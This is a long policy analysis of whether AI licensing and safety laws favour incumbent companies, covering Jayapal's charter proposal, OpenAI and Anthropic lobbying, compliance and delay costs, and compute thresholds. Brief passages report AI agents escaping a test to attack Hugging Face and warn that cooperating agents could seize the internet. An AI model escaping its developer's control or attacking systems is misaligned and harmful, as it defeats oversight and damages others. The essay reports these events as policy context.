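Licenses that limit corporate concentration seem unlikely to favor Big Tech. Google would probably have the most to give up, because it designs chips, runs a cloud service, trains the Gemini models and owns a search engine. Amazon makes its Nova models and also runs a cloud service and a retail business. Meta would have to choose between AI systems and social media.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also incumbents, but they would lose less under the separation rules because they mainly sell models. Their strongest competitors would lose the search, shopping and advertising profits that help pay for training. A separated Gemini company could keep competing, but it would have to find that money elsewhere. Jayapal's plan could therefore reduce the power of companies that span several layers while making the leading model companies safer from challenge.

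New developers would also benefit, because they could rent computing from a cloud company that had no model of its own to favor. But they might lose a source of investment. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and a ban on cross-ownership could prevent the next startup from raising money the same way. Whether new developers would be better off overall depends on details that Jayapal has not settled, including how separation would apply to particular corporate structures.

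### What the charter would ask of small companies

The harder problem for Jayapal is that every AI company would need a charter, and her $1 billion threshold only determines who approves it. Most recent proposals spare small developers. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, put its main duties on companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

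That threshold could catch new frontier companies early. Investors value a startup by what it might earn, so a company preparing to train a frontier model could be worth $1 billion before it had sold anything. The main duties in the June draft would not have applied to it, because it had no revenue. Under Jayapal's framework, it would need Congress's approval, as Google would. If established companies could keep operating while Congress considered their applications and new ones had to wait, the delay alone would protect the incumbents.

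Smaller companies would not have to go through Congress, but they would still have to meet the terms. Each would need an independent chief safety officer, and board seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Executives would have to sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. The company would also have to pay charter fees and maintain a shutdown system that federal inspectors could trigger. Google could easily meet these requirements, but a startup with ten employees would have to hire a safety officer, or give the job to one of the ten, before it had a product to sell.

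Jayapal has not defined "AI company", so the size of this problem is impossible to estimate. If the term covers only developers of the most capable models, the charter would apply to a handful of companies, nearly all of them rich. If it covers anyone who sells software built on another company's model, a two-person business offering a homework app might need a federal charter. It is also unclear whether the owner of a data center would need one.

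*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a pseudonymous commentary from amuse on X, proposes a practical test in discussing another bill, the FRONTIER Act: whether a new lab can understand its obligations, budget for them and meet them before its money runs out. That is a fair test for the charter too. Under the published terms, a small company could list most of its obligations, but it couldn't know how long approval would take or how much testing would cost.

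Wheeler's warning about golden tickets also applies here, and the antimonopoly literature has a version of it. Narechania and Sitaraman describe how American legislatures in the early nineteenth century chartered turnpikes, canals, railroads and banks as monopolies. They then tried to limit the damage with voting rules that gave power to customers who owned shares. So a charter can include conditions that protect the public and still keep competitors out.

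### How supporters answer

In The Capitol Forum, Jayapal wrote that limiting the market to companies that comply would break Big Tech's grip on AI and "allow alternative responsible AI models to emerge". This would be true if the big companies' power is what holds newcomers back. A developer that can't compete because its cloud supplier favors an in-house model might gladly accept a safety officer in return for fair treatment. But if newcomers struggle mainly because training is expensive, the charter would add to their costs without removing the main obstacle.

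Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework on other grounds. She argued that AI companies should have to accept public conditions before they start operating, as banks, pharmaceutical companies and nuclear plants already do, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. Her comparison is a reason to think a charter is legitimate, but it doesn't show that newcomers would find it easy to get one.

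Supporters have a reason to include small companies, since these could also cause many of the harms Jayapal describes. She begins her article with a 19-year-old who died after ChatGPT gave him dangerous advice about drugs. ChatGPT belongs to one of the largest AI companies, but a small company could build a chatbot that gave the same advice. This justifies rules for small companies that offer chatbots to the public, but it is a weaker reason to give each of them a union representative on the board.

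Congress could limit the power of the largest companies without requiring every AI company to get a charter. In 2021 Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which would have stopped dominant online platforms from owning other businesses that gave them a conflict of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved it. A similar law for AI could separate Google's cloud business from its AI models while letting startups work without permission. Congress could then require licenses only for models that might cause a catastrophe, whoever builds them.

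## What the leading companies have actually lobbied for

The leading AI companies would have good reason to lobby for licensing if they expected it to protect them. OpenAI lobbied for it in May 2023, when its CEO, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency that could grant and revoke licenses. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were urging Congress to pass binding safety rules, but neither was proposing that developers get permission before training or releasing a model.

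### OpenAI after 2023

Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025, at a Senate hearing on the AI race with China. He told Senator Ted Cruz that the United States was ahead by "not a huge amount of time", and that staying ahead would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Goldman (2025) noted in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S* that Altman barely mentioned AI safety, which he had brought up dozens of times in 2023. By that March, the top AI companies had also gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025).

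OpenAI's silence on licensing in 2025 is some evidence against the theory that it wanted a license to keep rivals out. DeepSeek had by then shown that a newcomer could match American models cheaply, so a barrier would have been more useful to OpenAI in 2025 than in 2023. But OpenAI may also have judged that the new administration would never create a licensing agency, in which case we can infer little from its silence about what it wanted.

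By June 2026 OpenAI was asking for mandatory rules again. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, evaluate the most capable models before public release. This differs from a license because CAISI could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

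The deadline matters because, as the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out, the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. In June 2026 it didn't have them. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer who worked on AI policy, says that much of CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for weeks. OpenAI did want Congress to fund the agency properly, and wanted mandatory evaluations to begin only once it was ready.

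Other parts of the blueprint would constrain OpenAI more. Large developers would have to hire outside auditors every year, report serious incidents and protect their unreleased weights from theft, and they would face enforceable consequences if they failed. OpenAI also wrote that liability law should not give companies "blanket safe harbors". Erickson had argued that a company seeking protection from rivals would favor audits and avoid liability. OpenAI favored audits but also accepted liability in principle. However, one general sentence is a much weaker commitment than support for an actual liability bill.

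In exchange, OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks. In a policy agenda published a day later, OpenAI (2026) endorsed the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and called for federal law to replace them once a comprehensive framework was in place. OpenAI originally opposed California's law and later pushed to toughen it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

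OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, made the most direct appeal on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), he asked for mandatory national rules that cover "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier but exempt startups and small developers. He wanted the rules to avoid "entrenching incumbents", and argued that they would reduce the concentration of power because, for now, the laboratories mostly set their own safety rules. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had earlier declined to support, and said OpenAI had changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

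In his essay, Lehane asked Congress for common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. Stanciuc reported that Lehane had asked Congress for mandatory evaluation gates before deployment, which would come close to a license, but the essay describes the gate as something OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model before using the model more widely inside the company. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI also backed the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require those audits.

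A month later Altman sounded more like he had in 2025. He told Politico that he favored a "lighter touch regulatory stance" and that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) took this as a sign that the industry welcomes regulation only if "it has designed" the rules. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant ordinary harms and Lehane meant catastrophic ones, but a legislator could reasonably wonder which of them spoke for OpenAI.

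### Anthropic's framework and its private draft

In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that House Republicans had put into President Trump's tax bill. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company privately lobbied members of Congress to vote against it. The lobbying led White House officials to see Anthropic as an obstacle, at a time when most technology executives were courting the administration. Amodei then argued publicly against the ban in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" and asking for a federal transparency standard, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. Anthropic was therefore defending the states' right to regulate and asking for a disclosure rule, not for licensing.

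A year later it wanted more. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that governments regulate a developer that meets two tests:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Under Anthropic's proposal, a startup that had trained a large enough model would be exempt if it had no revenue and spent $400 million a year on research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the proposal would let governments block or deter the release of a covered developer's model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and impose fines tied to the developer's worldwide revenue. Anthropic also backed these ideas with a donation to Public First Action, a political group.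 In explaining the donation, it wrote that transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments needed a way to slow or block dangerous models.

Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", was even more urgent. He warned that AI agents working together might seize the whole internet in six months to a year, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

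On 16 October Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. A spokesperson said that it put the June framework's proposals into legislation, so it presumably covers developers by the same two tests or similar ones. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* relayed how the government could stop a model:

1. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically review each developer and its models. The developer may pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
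2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill has to tell the department within 72 hours.
3. The department can't halt the model itself, but it can ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to do so.
4. The judge can suspend the model if it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people.

The risk also has to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency or official could suspend the model.

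This is a high bar. The break-in at Hugging Face in July was a cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped from a test, but the department would still have had to persuade a judge that enormous damage or dozens of casualties were imminent. The draft also seems narrower than the framework, which referred to a "significant" risk rather than an imminent one. That difference could be crucial if Amodei is right about the next six to twelve months. A model that might help take over the internet in eight months is surely a significant risk, but a judge could reasonably decide that it isn't an imminent one.

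The draft would replace state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, CNA reported, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

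### Whether any of these is a license

Only the first of the companies' proposals would clearly keep a model off the market if officials did nothing.

| Date | Company | What it asked for | Could a developer release a model if officials did nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | An agency to license the most capable models | No |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | "Sensible regulation" that doesn't slow companies down | Yes |
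| June 2025 | Anthropic | A federal transparency standard | Yes |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Federal testing before release, without a veto | Yes, after the deadline |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Government power to block dangerous deployments | Yes |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | A joint slowdown, and rules for every American frontier company | Yes, unless the rules required prior approval |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Outside evaluators, and court orders to halt a model | Yes |

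Among the later proposals, OpenAI's testing plan comes closest to licensing. It resembles the review in Gottheimer's bill, but developers would only have to say publicly how they responded to the reviewers' recommendations, not act on them before release.

Amodei's comparisons suggest something stricter than his company's draft. The Los Angeles Times reported that he wanted "more serious and binding regulation", like that of cars, airplanes and drugs, and modeled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration. American carmakers certify their own cars, but an agency must approve an airliner before it can carry passengers and a drug before it can go on sale. An AI law modeled on the rules for airliners or drugs would be a licensing law. Under Anthropic's draft, a model stays on the market until the government wins in court.

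Both companies also had recent experience of something close to licensing. President Trump's order of June 2026 set up officially voluntary testing, but Hyperdimensional called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Anthropic had to cut off access to two models on 12 June because of export restrictions, and restored it on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of American companies, reportedly at the government's request. Hyperdimensional complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission.

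The first companies subject to an informal American license were two incumbents, and it hurt them. After that, Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a written test, a judge and a ban on intervention by other agencies. People worried about catastrophe may think these provisions would make it harder to stop a dangerous model quickly. It is also unclear whether the provisions would have prevented the June episode, since a court would have to decide whether an export restriction counts as suspending a model.

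### Influence through ideas and evidence

Companies can also influence legislators by changing what legislators believe about AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including the one where Altman proposed licensing. Leach grouped statements by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses kept using and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies have to lead it so that it reflects American values.

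Leach argues that these ideas made strong regulation seem impossible or unpatriotic. Senator Blumenthal, for example, said a pause in AI development was not going to happen, and she concludes that neither he nor Altman would consider rules to slow AI or limit the companies' power. But Altman had asked for a licensing agency at the first of these hearings, and Blumenthal proposed a licensing regime with Hawley that September. Both men thought AI was coming regardless, but they still wanted the government to be able to refuse permission. Her study is good evidence that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but weaker evidence that the senators got these ideas from the executives or that the ideas ruled out licensing.

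According to the legal article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), legislators know they don't understand AI well, so they ask people who do, many of whom work for the dominant companies. Their advice could make a rule favor those companies even if every expert answered honestly, because an engineer who has only worked at a large laboratory may take its budget and staff for granted.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of influence in public comments to federal agencies. It used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. If businesses were swamping officials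 with technical material, their comments should have cited more of it than other people's did.

The finding is evidence against only one theory of how capture happens. A citation count can't show whom an agency listened to, and Tran and colleagues review earlier research which found that well-funded commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. A study of public comments would also miss a draft bill that a company shows privately to members of Congress.

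Tran and colleagues also cite a 2025 argument by Yew and Judge that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI companies. Yew and Judge expect weak rules, which is nearly the reverse of Ng and Andreessen's charge that talk of danger will produce rules too strict for newcomers to meet. The companies' 2026 proposals don't fit Yew and Judge's prediction neatly either, because the testing and audits would be mandatory. But the standards would be technical, and the companies' own experts would have a lot of influence over what they contain.

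### What the companies seem to want

The best evidence that companies want licensing as a barrier is still Altman's 2023 testimony. Most of the record since then suggests otherwise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) claims that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. The paper argues against a central AI regulator, so it has no obvious reason to defend companies that ask for one. It also suggests that an AI company has reason to fear a licensing agency, because AI threatens the income of lawyers, universities, media companies and the health care industry, any of which might try to influence the agency.

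Another reading is that the companies praise regulation in general but resist any rule that would bind them. OpenAI's missing veto and Anthropic's imminence test support this reading. Anthropic's private draft also seems to give the government less power than its public framework did, and a company has less reason to posture in a document it expects to stay private. But if OpenAI and Anthropic only wanted to avoid regulation, they could have stayed quiet in 2026. Instead, they asked for yearly audits or regular outside evaluations that Congress had not required, and Anthropic had already angered the White House by trying to preserve state regulation.

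Both companies will accept binding duties to test, disclose and submit to outside checks, but they want to keep the decision to release a model, or at least make the government go to court to take that decision from them. They also want one set of federal rules in place of many state ones. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Representative Sam Liccardo said that large developers and safety advocates both already support disclosure and third-party audits, but he did not list licensing among the measures with that shared support.

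Google, Meta and Microsoft have different businesses to protect than OpenAI and Anthropic do, and Meta in particular has had open-weight models to defend. Private lobbying tends to become public only when someone leaks it, as happened with Anthropic's draft.

Knowing what every company wanted would not settle whether licensing entrenches incumbents. Suppose Altman asked for a license in 2023 purely to keep rivals out. An agency that tested models quickly and free of charge, and approved every one that passed, would have done little to keep them out. Suppose instead that Anthropic wants outside evaluators only because it fears a catastrophe. If there are few qualified evaluators and the largest laboratories book most of their time, a new competitor big enough to be covered could still wait months for a review.

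Companies can also profit from rules they never asked for. Large technology companies have often turned existing regulation to their advantage, according to the same 2025 framework that expresses doubt that the industry lobbies for moats. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a match between a company's wishes and a law doesn't establish capture by itself, since a good rule may also suit the company. For a new laboratory, the important parts of Anthropic's draft are how much a registered evaluator charges and how long the review takes, and neither depends on why Anthropic proposed it.

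## What compliance would cost, and whether thresholds spare smaller developers

A licensing law could favor large companies even if nobody designed it to, because some compliance costs are the same for a company of any size. If these costs came to $10 million, for example, they would use up 20 percent of a $50 million budget for building models, but only 1 percent of a $1 billion budget.

Real costs are only partly fixed. A company with ten models has more to report than a company with one, and its auditors have more people to interview. Suppose instead that compliance costs $2 million plus 0.8 percent of a developer's budget. The large developer still pays $10 million, or 1 percent of its budget, but the small one pays $2.4 million, or just under 5 percent. That share is about five times the large developer's, instead of twenty times.

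The $10 million is an assumption, and the bills before Congress offer little basis for a firmer figure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still in committee, would require large developers to hire an auditor every year, but it gives no figure for what an audit should cost. It would set their registration fee at whatever covers the government's expenses. Even a good estimate of audit costs would leave out the time a developer spends waiting for a decision, a burden that sets a license apart from most lighter rules.

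### The cost of waiting

Suppose a developer spends $10 million on licensing paperwork and $80 million a month on staff, chips and electricity. If an agency takes three months to approve its new model, the wait costs $240 million, or 24 times as much as the paperwork.

That figure is too high if the company's engineers can start on the next model during the wait and some of its chips can be used for other work. If half the spending stays productive, the wait costs $120 million, which is still 12 times the cost of the paperwork. Neither figure includes lost sales. When rivals release better models every few months, a model released three months late will earn less.

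An incumbent would have to wait too, but it could keep selling its previous model. A newcomer with no product and $480 million in the bank would run out of money in six months at this rate, unless investors were willing to put more into a company that might never get its license.

Repeated reviews could partly reverse this. Under Gottheimer's bill, a company that made four substantial modifications a year could spend four months in 30-day reviews, while a newcomer with a single model might wait only once. Established companies tend to update their models more often, so they might lose more time in total, although they could withstand the delays better.

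A deadline like the one in Gottheimer's bill limits the cost of delay. For a developer spending $80 million a month, a review of 30 to 60 days would cost about $80 million to $160 million. Without a deadline, a startup can't tell its investors how much money it will need. Commentary from amuse on X imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and the wait for an appointment is nine months. At the same rate of spending, a nine-month wait would cost an AI developer $720 million, even if the inspection were free.

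Disclosure rules mostly avoid delaying a model's release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could publish its report on a new model on the day of release, and California's law allows the same. Legislators worried about entrenchment should therefore pay more attention to how long a license takes to get than to how much paperwork it requires.

### Barriers that exist without a license

Building a frontier model is already too expensive for nearly everyone. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that five to ten American companies produce them.

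Three business-school professors explain why the number may stay small. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, argue that patents and secrecy probably won't keep newcomers out for long. Newcomers will struggle because they lack what economists call complementary assets, the things a company needs besides an invention in order to make money from it. Several of these are hard to get in AI:

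- **Computing power.** In 2024 Meta planned to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of the year, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. Serving customers takes still more. One informal analysis suggested that running ChatGPT might cost more each week than it had cost to train GPT-4.
- **Data.** Much training data comes from the public web, but copyright holders are suing over its use. If developers have to pay for licenses to use this material, only rich ones may be able to assemble enough of it. Developers with many users also collect more corrections and complaints, which they can use to improve their models.
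- **Talent.** Training a model involves a lot of trial and error. Engineers learn which settings to try by working on large models, and most of the places to do that are large companies. This advantage weakens as engineers change jobs.
- **Safety systems.** An established developer already has people who test models, run audits and handle complaints.

Regulation could add to the other barriers to entry. Azoulay and colleagues wrote that strict safety requirements might let the leading companies "further reinforce their lead", and compared this to what happened after Europe's data-protection law. They did not estimate how large the effect would be.

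Their general argument relies on the history of other technologies, but they mention an exception from biology. An academic laboratory produced RoseTTAFold, a model that predicts protein structures, soon after Google DeepMind produced AlphaFold. The training data were mostly public and the computing was affordable. They also acknowledge that the most important asset may be one nobody has identified yet, in which case today's leaders could lose to companies that don't exist yet.

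Customers' experience with an incumbent's model also protects the incumbent. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a business that builds an application on an established developer's model. Over time, its staff learn where the model fails and how to get good results from it, and much of this knowledge is useless with another model. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs the business $1 million to adapt any unfamiliar model and $200,000 to adapt a new version of the one it knows. A rival's model would then have to be worth $800,000 more to the business before the business would switch. The paper uses a mathematical model of such a market, so it shows how customers can get locked in but not how many of them are.

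Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for newcomers might be a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to weaken its competitors. They had Meta in mind but doubted it would keep giving its models away. Xu and colleagues note that Meta introduced its Muse Spark model in 2026 without publishing the weights.

Spending $10 million on compliance adds a tenth of one percent to the cost of $10 billion of chips. Paperwork therefore can't explain why so few companies build frontier models, and abolishing it wouldn't enable many more to do so. But a rule can still entrench incumbents by adding to the difficulty newcomers already face. The few companies that can raise a billion dollars are the incumbents' most likely challengers, and a long wait for a license could stop one of them after it had overcome every other obstacle.

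### Where four laws draw the line

Legislators usually try to spare small developers by setting a threshold. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), the European Union's AI Act sets a low one, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which GPT-4's already did. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets its threshold ten times higher and puts most of its duties on companies with high revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) measures computing in dollars.

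| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the company | Who can change the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or a finding that the model has "high impact capabilities" | None | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | For the heavier duties, more than $500 million in revenue the year before | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
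| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million in revenue from the system the year before | The Department of Homeland Security, by yearly rule |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | "Large": more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. "Very large": more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | A Commerce Department official, who can only raise them |

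None of these four is a licensing law in the sense used here, but a legislature could use any of the tests in the table to decide when to require a license.

The Kill Switch Act would apply only to a company that had already earned a great deal from its model, and it would exempt companies that offered the model solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A newcomer could therefore build and sell a very powerful system for some time before it had to comply. The EU's presumption, by contrast, can apply to a developer that has never earned anything.

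### Four invented developers

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and each includes all the duties of the tiers below it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill adds a company's revenue and spending to those of its affiliates. These four developers are invented, and each offers its models in Europe and the United States. The money figures cover the past 36 months.

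| Developer | Largest training run | AI spending | Revenue | Tier under the FRONTIER Act | Coverage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 × 10^25 | $90 million | None | None | EU |
| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | $4 billion | $20 million | Frontier developer | EU; SB 53's lighter duties |
| Cedar | 2 × 10^26 | $1.2 billion | $60 million | Large | EU; SB 53's lighter duties |
| Dogwood | 10^27 | $30 billion | $40 billion, mostly from AI | Very large | EU; SB 53's full duties; Kill Switch Act |

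Their duties under the FRONTIER Act would be:

- **Alder** would have none.
- **Birch** would publish a report with each new frontier model, describing its intended uses, its restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk under a safety framework. It would tell the government about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.
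- **Cedar** would do all of that. It would also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, hire an independent auditor every year, register and pay a fee, and normally send the government a summary every three months of the risks from models it uses internally.
- **Dogwood** would do everything Cedar does and retain an assessor licensed by the government, who would report at least twice a year on whether its precautions were adequate.

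The Secretary of Commerce could order Birch, Cedar or Dogwood to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Cedar and Dogwood could not legally develop or operate a frontier model without registering, but to register they would only have to pay the fee and file a form naming their owners, offices and contacts. This requirement is weaker than a license because the bill gives officials no power to refuse a complete filing.

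The tiers limit how heavy the burden can get relative to a company's spending. A company counts as large only if it spends at least $1 billion on AI over 36 months, an average of about $333 million a year. Compliance costs of $10 million a year would be at most 3 percent of that company's AI spending, and at most 0.3 percent for a very large company. Compliance would have to cost about $67 million a year before any company in Cedar's tier lost 20 percent of its budget, as the small developer did in the first example.

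Fines could be a heavier burden. For most violations, the maximum is $1 million per day per violation for both Birch and Dogwood. If Birch published a required report a month late, it could owe up to $30 million, more than it has earned in three years, though a court could impose less. Anthropic's framework would instead tie fines to a developer's worldwide revenue, which would be easier on a newcomer and a greater threat to an incumbent.

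Birch has spent more than three times as much as Cedar but has fewer duties because it has sold so little. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have treated the two alike, because neither comes close to the draft's $500 million revenue test. The July bill set a much lower revenue test and added a spending test, but a company has to meet both. This helps a startup that has raised a lot of money but not yet found customers. It also means a very well-funded laboratory could build some of the most powerful models in the world without an audit, as long as it kept them off the market.

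Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That fairly describes the audits and assessments, but the requirements for reports on new models and safety incidents have no minimum company size, so they would apply to more developers as computing got cheaper.

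One definition in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, could also cover companies that have never trained a large model. Both the Act and California's SB 53 count the operations in a model's original training run together with those in any later fine-tuning, which is extra training to adapt the model. SB 53 covers only a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to reach the threshold. The FRONTIER Act is less clear, so someone could argue that a startup has "trained" a frontier model when it has spent $100,000 adapting a model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The sponsors probably don't mean this, and they could rule it out by copying SB 53's wording.

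### Why training compute is a shaky measure

A compute threshold works best if the models that took the most computing to train are also the most dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had shown models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used that threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

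In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which did not suit a plan to regulate models by the computing used to train them. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to reason through a question before answering. It performed better when it had more time to think, so its abilities depended partly on how much computing it used after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, was better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

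SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act partly address this problem by counting reinforcement learning as training. A model that used 7 × 10^25 operations in initial training and 4 × 10^25 in later reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26, just over the threshold. But neither counts the computing a model uses to answer questions.

The computation behind a distilled model is harder to count. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, which gives it many of the larger model's abilities at much lower cost. If the large model took 3 × 10^26 operations and the small one takes 10^25, the small model falls far below the threshold unless regulators also count the operations used to train the large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar question about data that one model generates to train another. They also ask whether to count a failed run that a developer had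 to restart, or the continued learning of a model already in use. Regulators could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently, and companies would have reason to choose whichever method kept their total low.

Regulators can now find the leading developers by looking for whoever buys huge numbers of chips. Caputo worries that if enormous training runs stopped being the main route to better models, smaller companies could reach the frontier with better methods, and regulators would have many more developers to watch and fewer ways to find them. He was writing in early 2025, when several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large runs, and he acknowledged that others disputed whether progress from larger runs was ending.

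Many of these mistakes are harmless or even helpful to competition. A startup that finds a way to make a capable model with less compute stays below the threshold and doesn't need a license, while its larger rivals do. The drawback is for safety, because the startup's model may be just as dangerous. A compute threshold could therefore satisfy someone who mainly fears entrenchment but seem far too loose to someone who fears extinction.

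### What happens when computing gets cheaper

A threshold that covers only the largest companies today may later cover much smaller ones. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million and the price of computing halves every two years. The same run would cost $25 million after four years and $12.5 million after six. If compliance still costs $10 million, it rises from 10 percent of the cost of the run to 40 percent and then 80 percent. The halving rate is invented, but any steady fall in computing prices has this effect. Training becomes cheaper while compliance costs the same, so the law becomes a larger part of what keeps newcomers out.

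California legislators saw this problem in 2024 and amended SB 1047 to cover only models that passed the 10^26 test and cost at least $100 million in computing. The developer with a $50 million budget in the first example could not have trained such a model. The Kill Switch Act uses a similar dollar amount as its only threshold, calculated at current cloud prices. If those prices fell by half, a developer could use twice as many operations before the bill applied, without any change to the law.

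Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but never lower them. The ban on lowering them protects small developers from an agency that wants to expand its authority, but it conflicts with another part of the bill, which requires the official to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others. If researchers found that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a biological weapon, only Congress could extend the law to it.

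The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security broaden or narrow the Act's definitions every year, after considering both the cost to small businesses and the need to cover work on dangerous capabilities. This flexibility is better for safety, but a startup exempt one year couldn't be sure of being exempt the next. SB 53 addresses that uncertainty more directly. When the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell if the law will cover them before they start training or release a model.

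### Whether a threshold discourages growth

A company just below a threshold may have a reason to stay there. Suppose Cedar had earned $49 million over 36 months instead of $60 million. Another $2 million in sales would move it into the large tier. If the extra duties cost $10 million a year, it would lose money on those sales.

This is very unlikely to stop Cedar. A company that has spent more than $1 billion on AI expects to earn far more than $50 million, and its investors would not let it turn customers away to save $10 million. It might delay a few contracts until its auditor was ready. The same applies at California's $500 million threshold, where $10 million is only 2 percent of revenue.

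Companies are more likely to stay below a compute threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 6 percent and finish just under a threshold of 10^26, probably with little effect on the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to do this, and expect regulators to respond by auditing how companies count operations. The audits would cost everyone money without making any model safer.

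Developers have more reason to stay below a threshold when crossing it adds many duties at once. The FRONTIER Act's tiers reduce this incentive by adding duties in stages, and a company that newly counts as large or very large would have at least 90 days before its main new duties began. A license is harder to split into stages, because a developer either needs permission or doesn't. A law could still make the review lighter for smaller developers, or have the government pay for it.

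### Regulating companies instead of models

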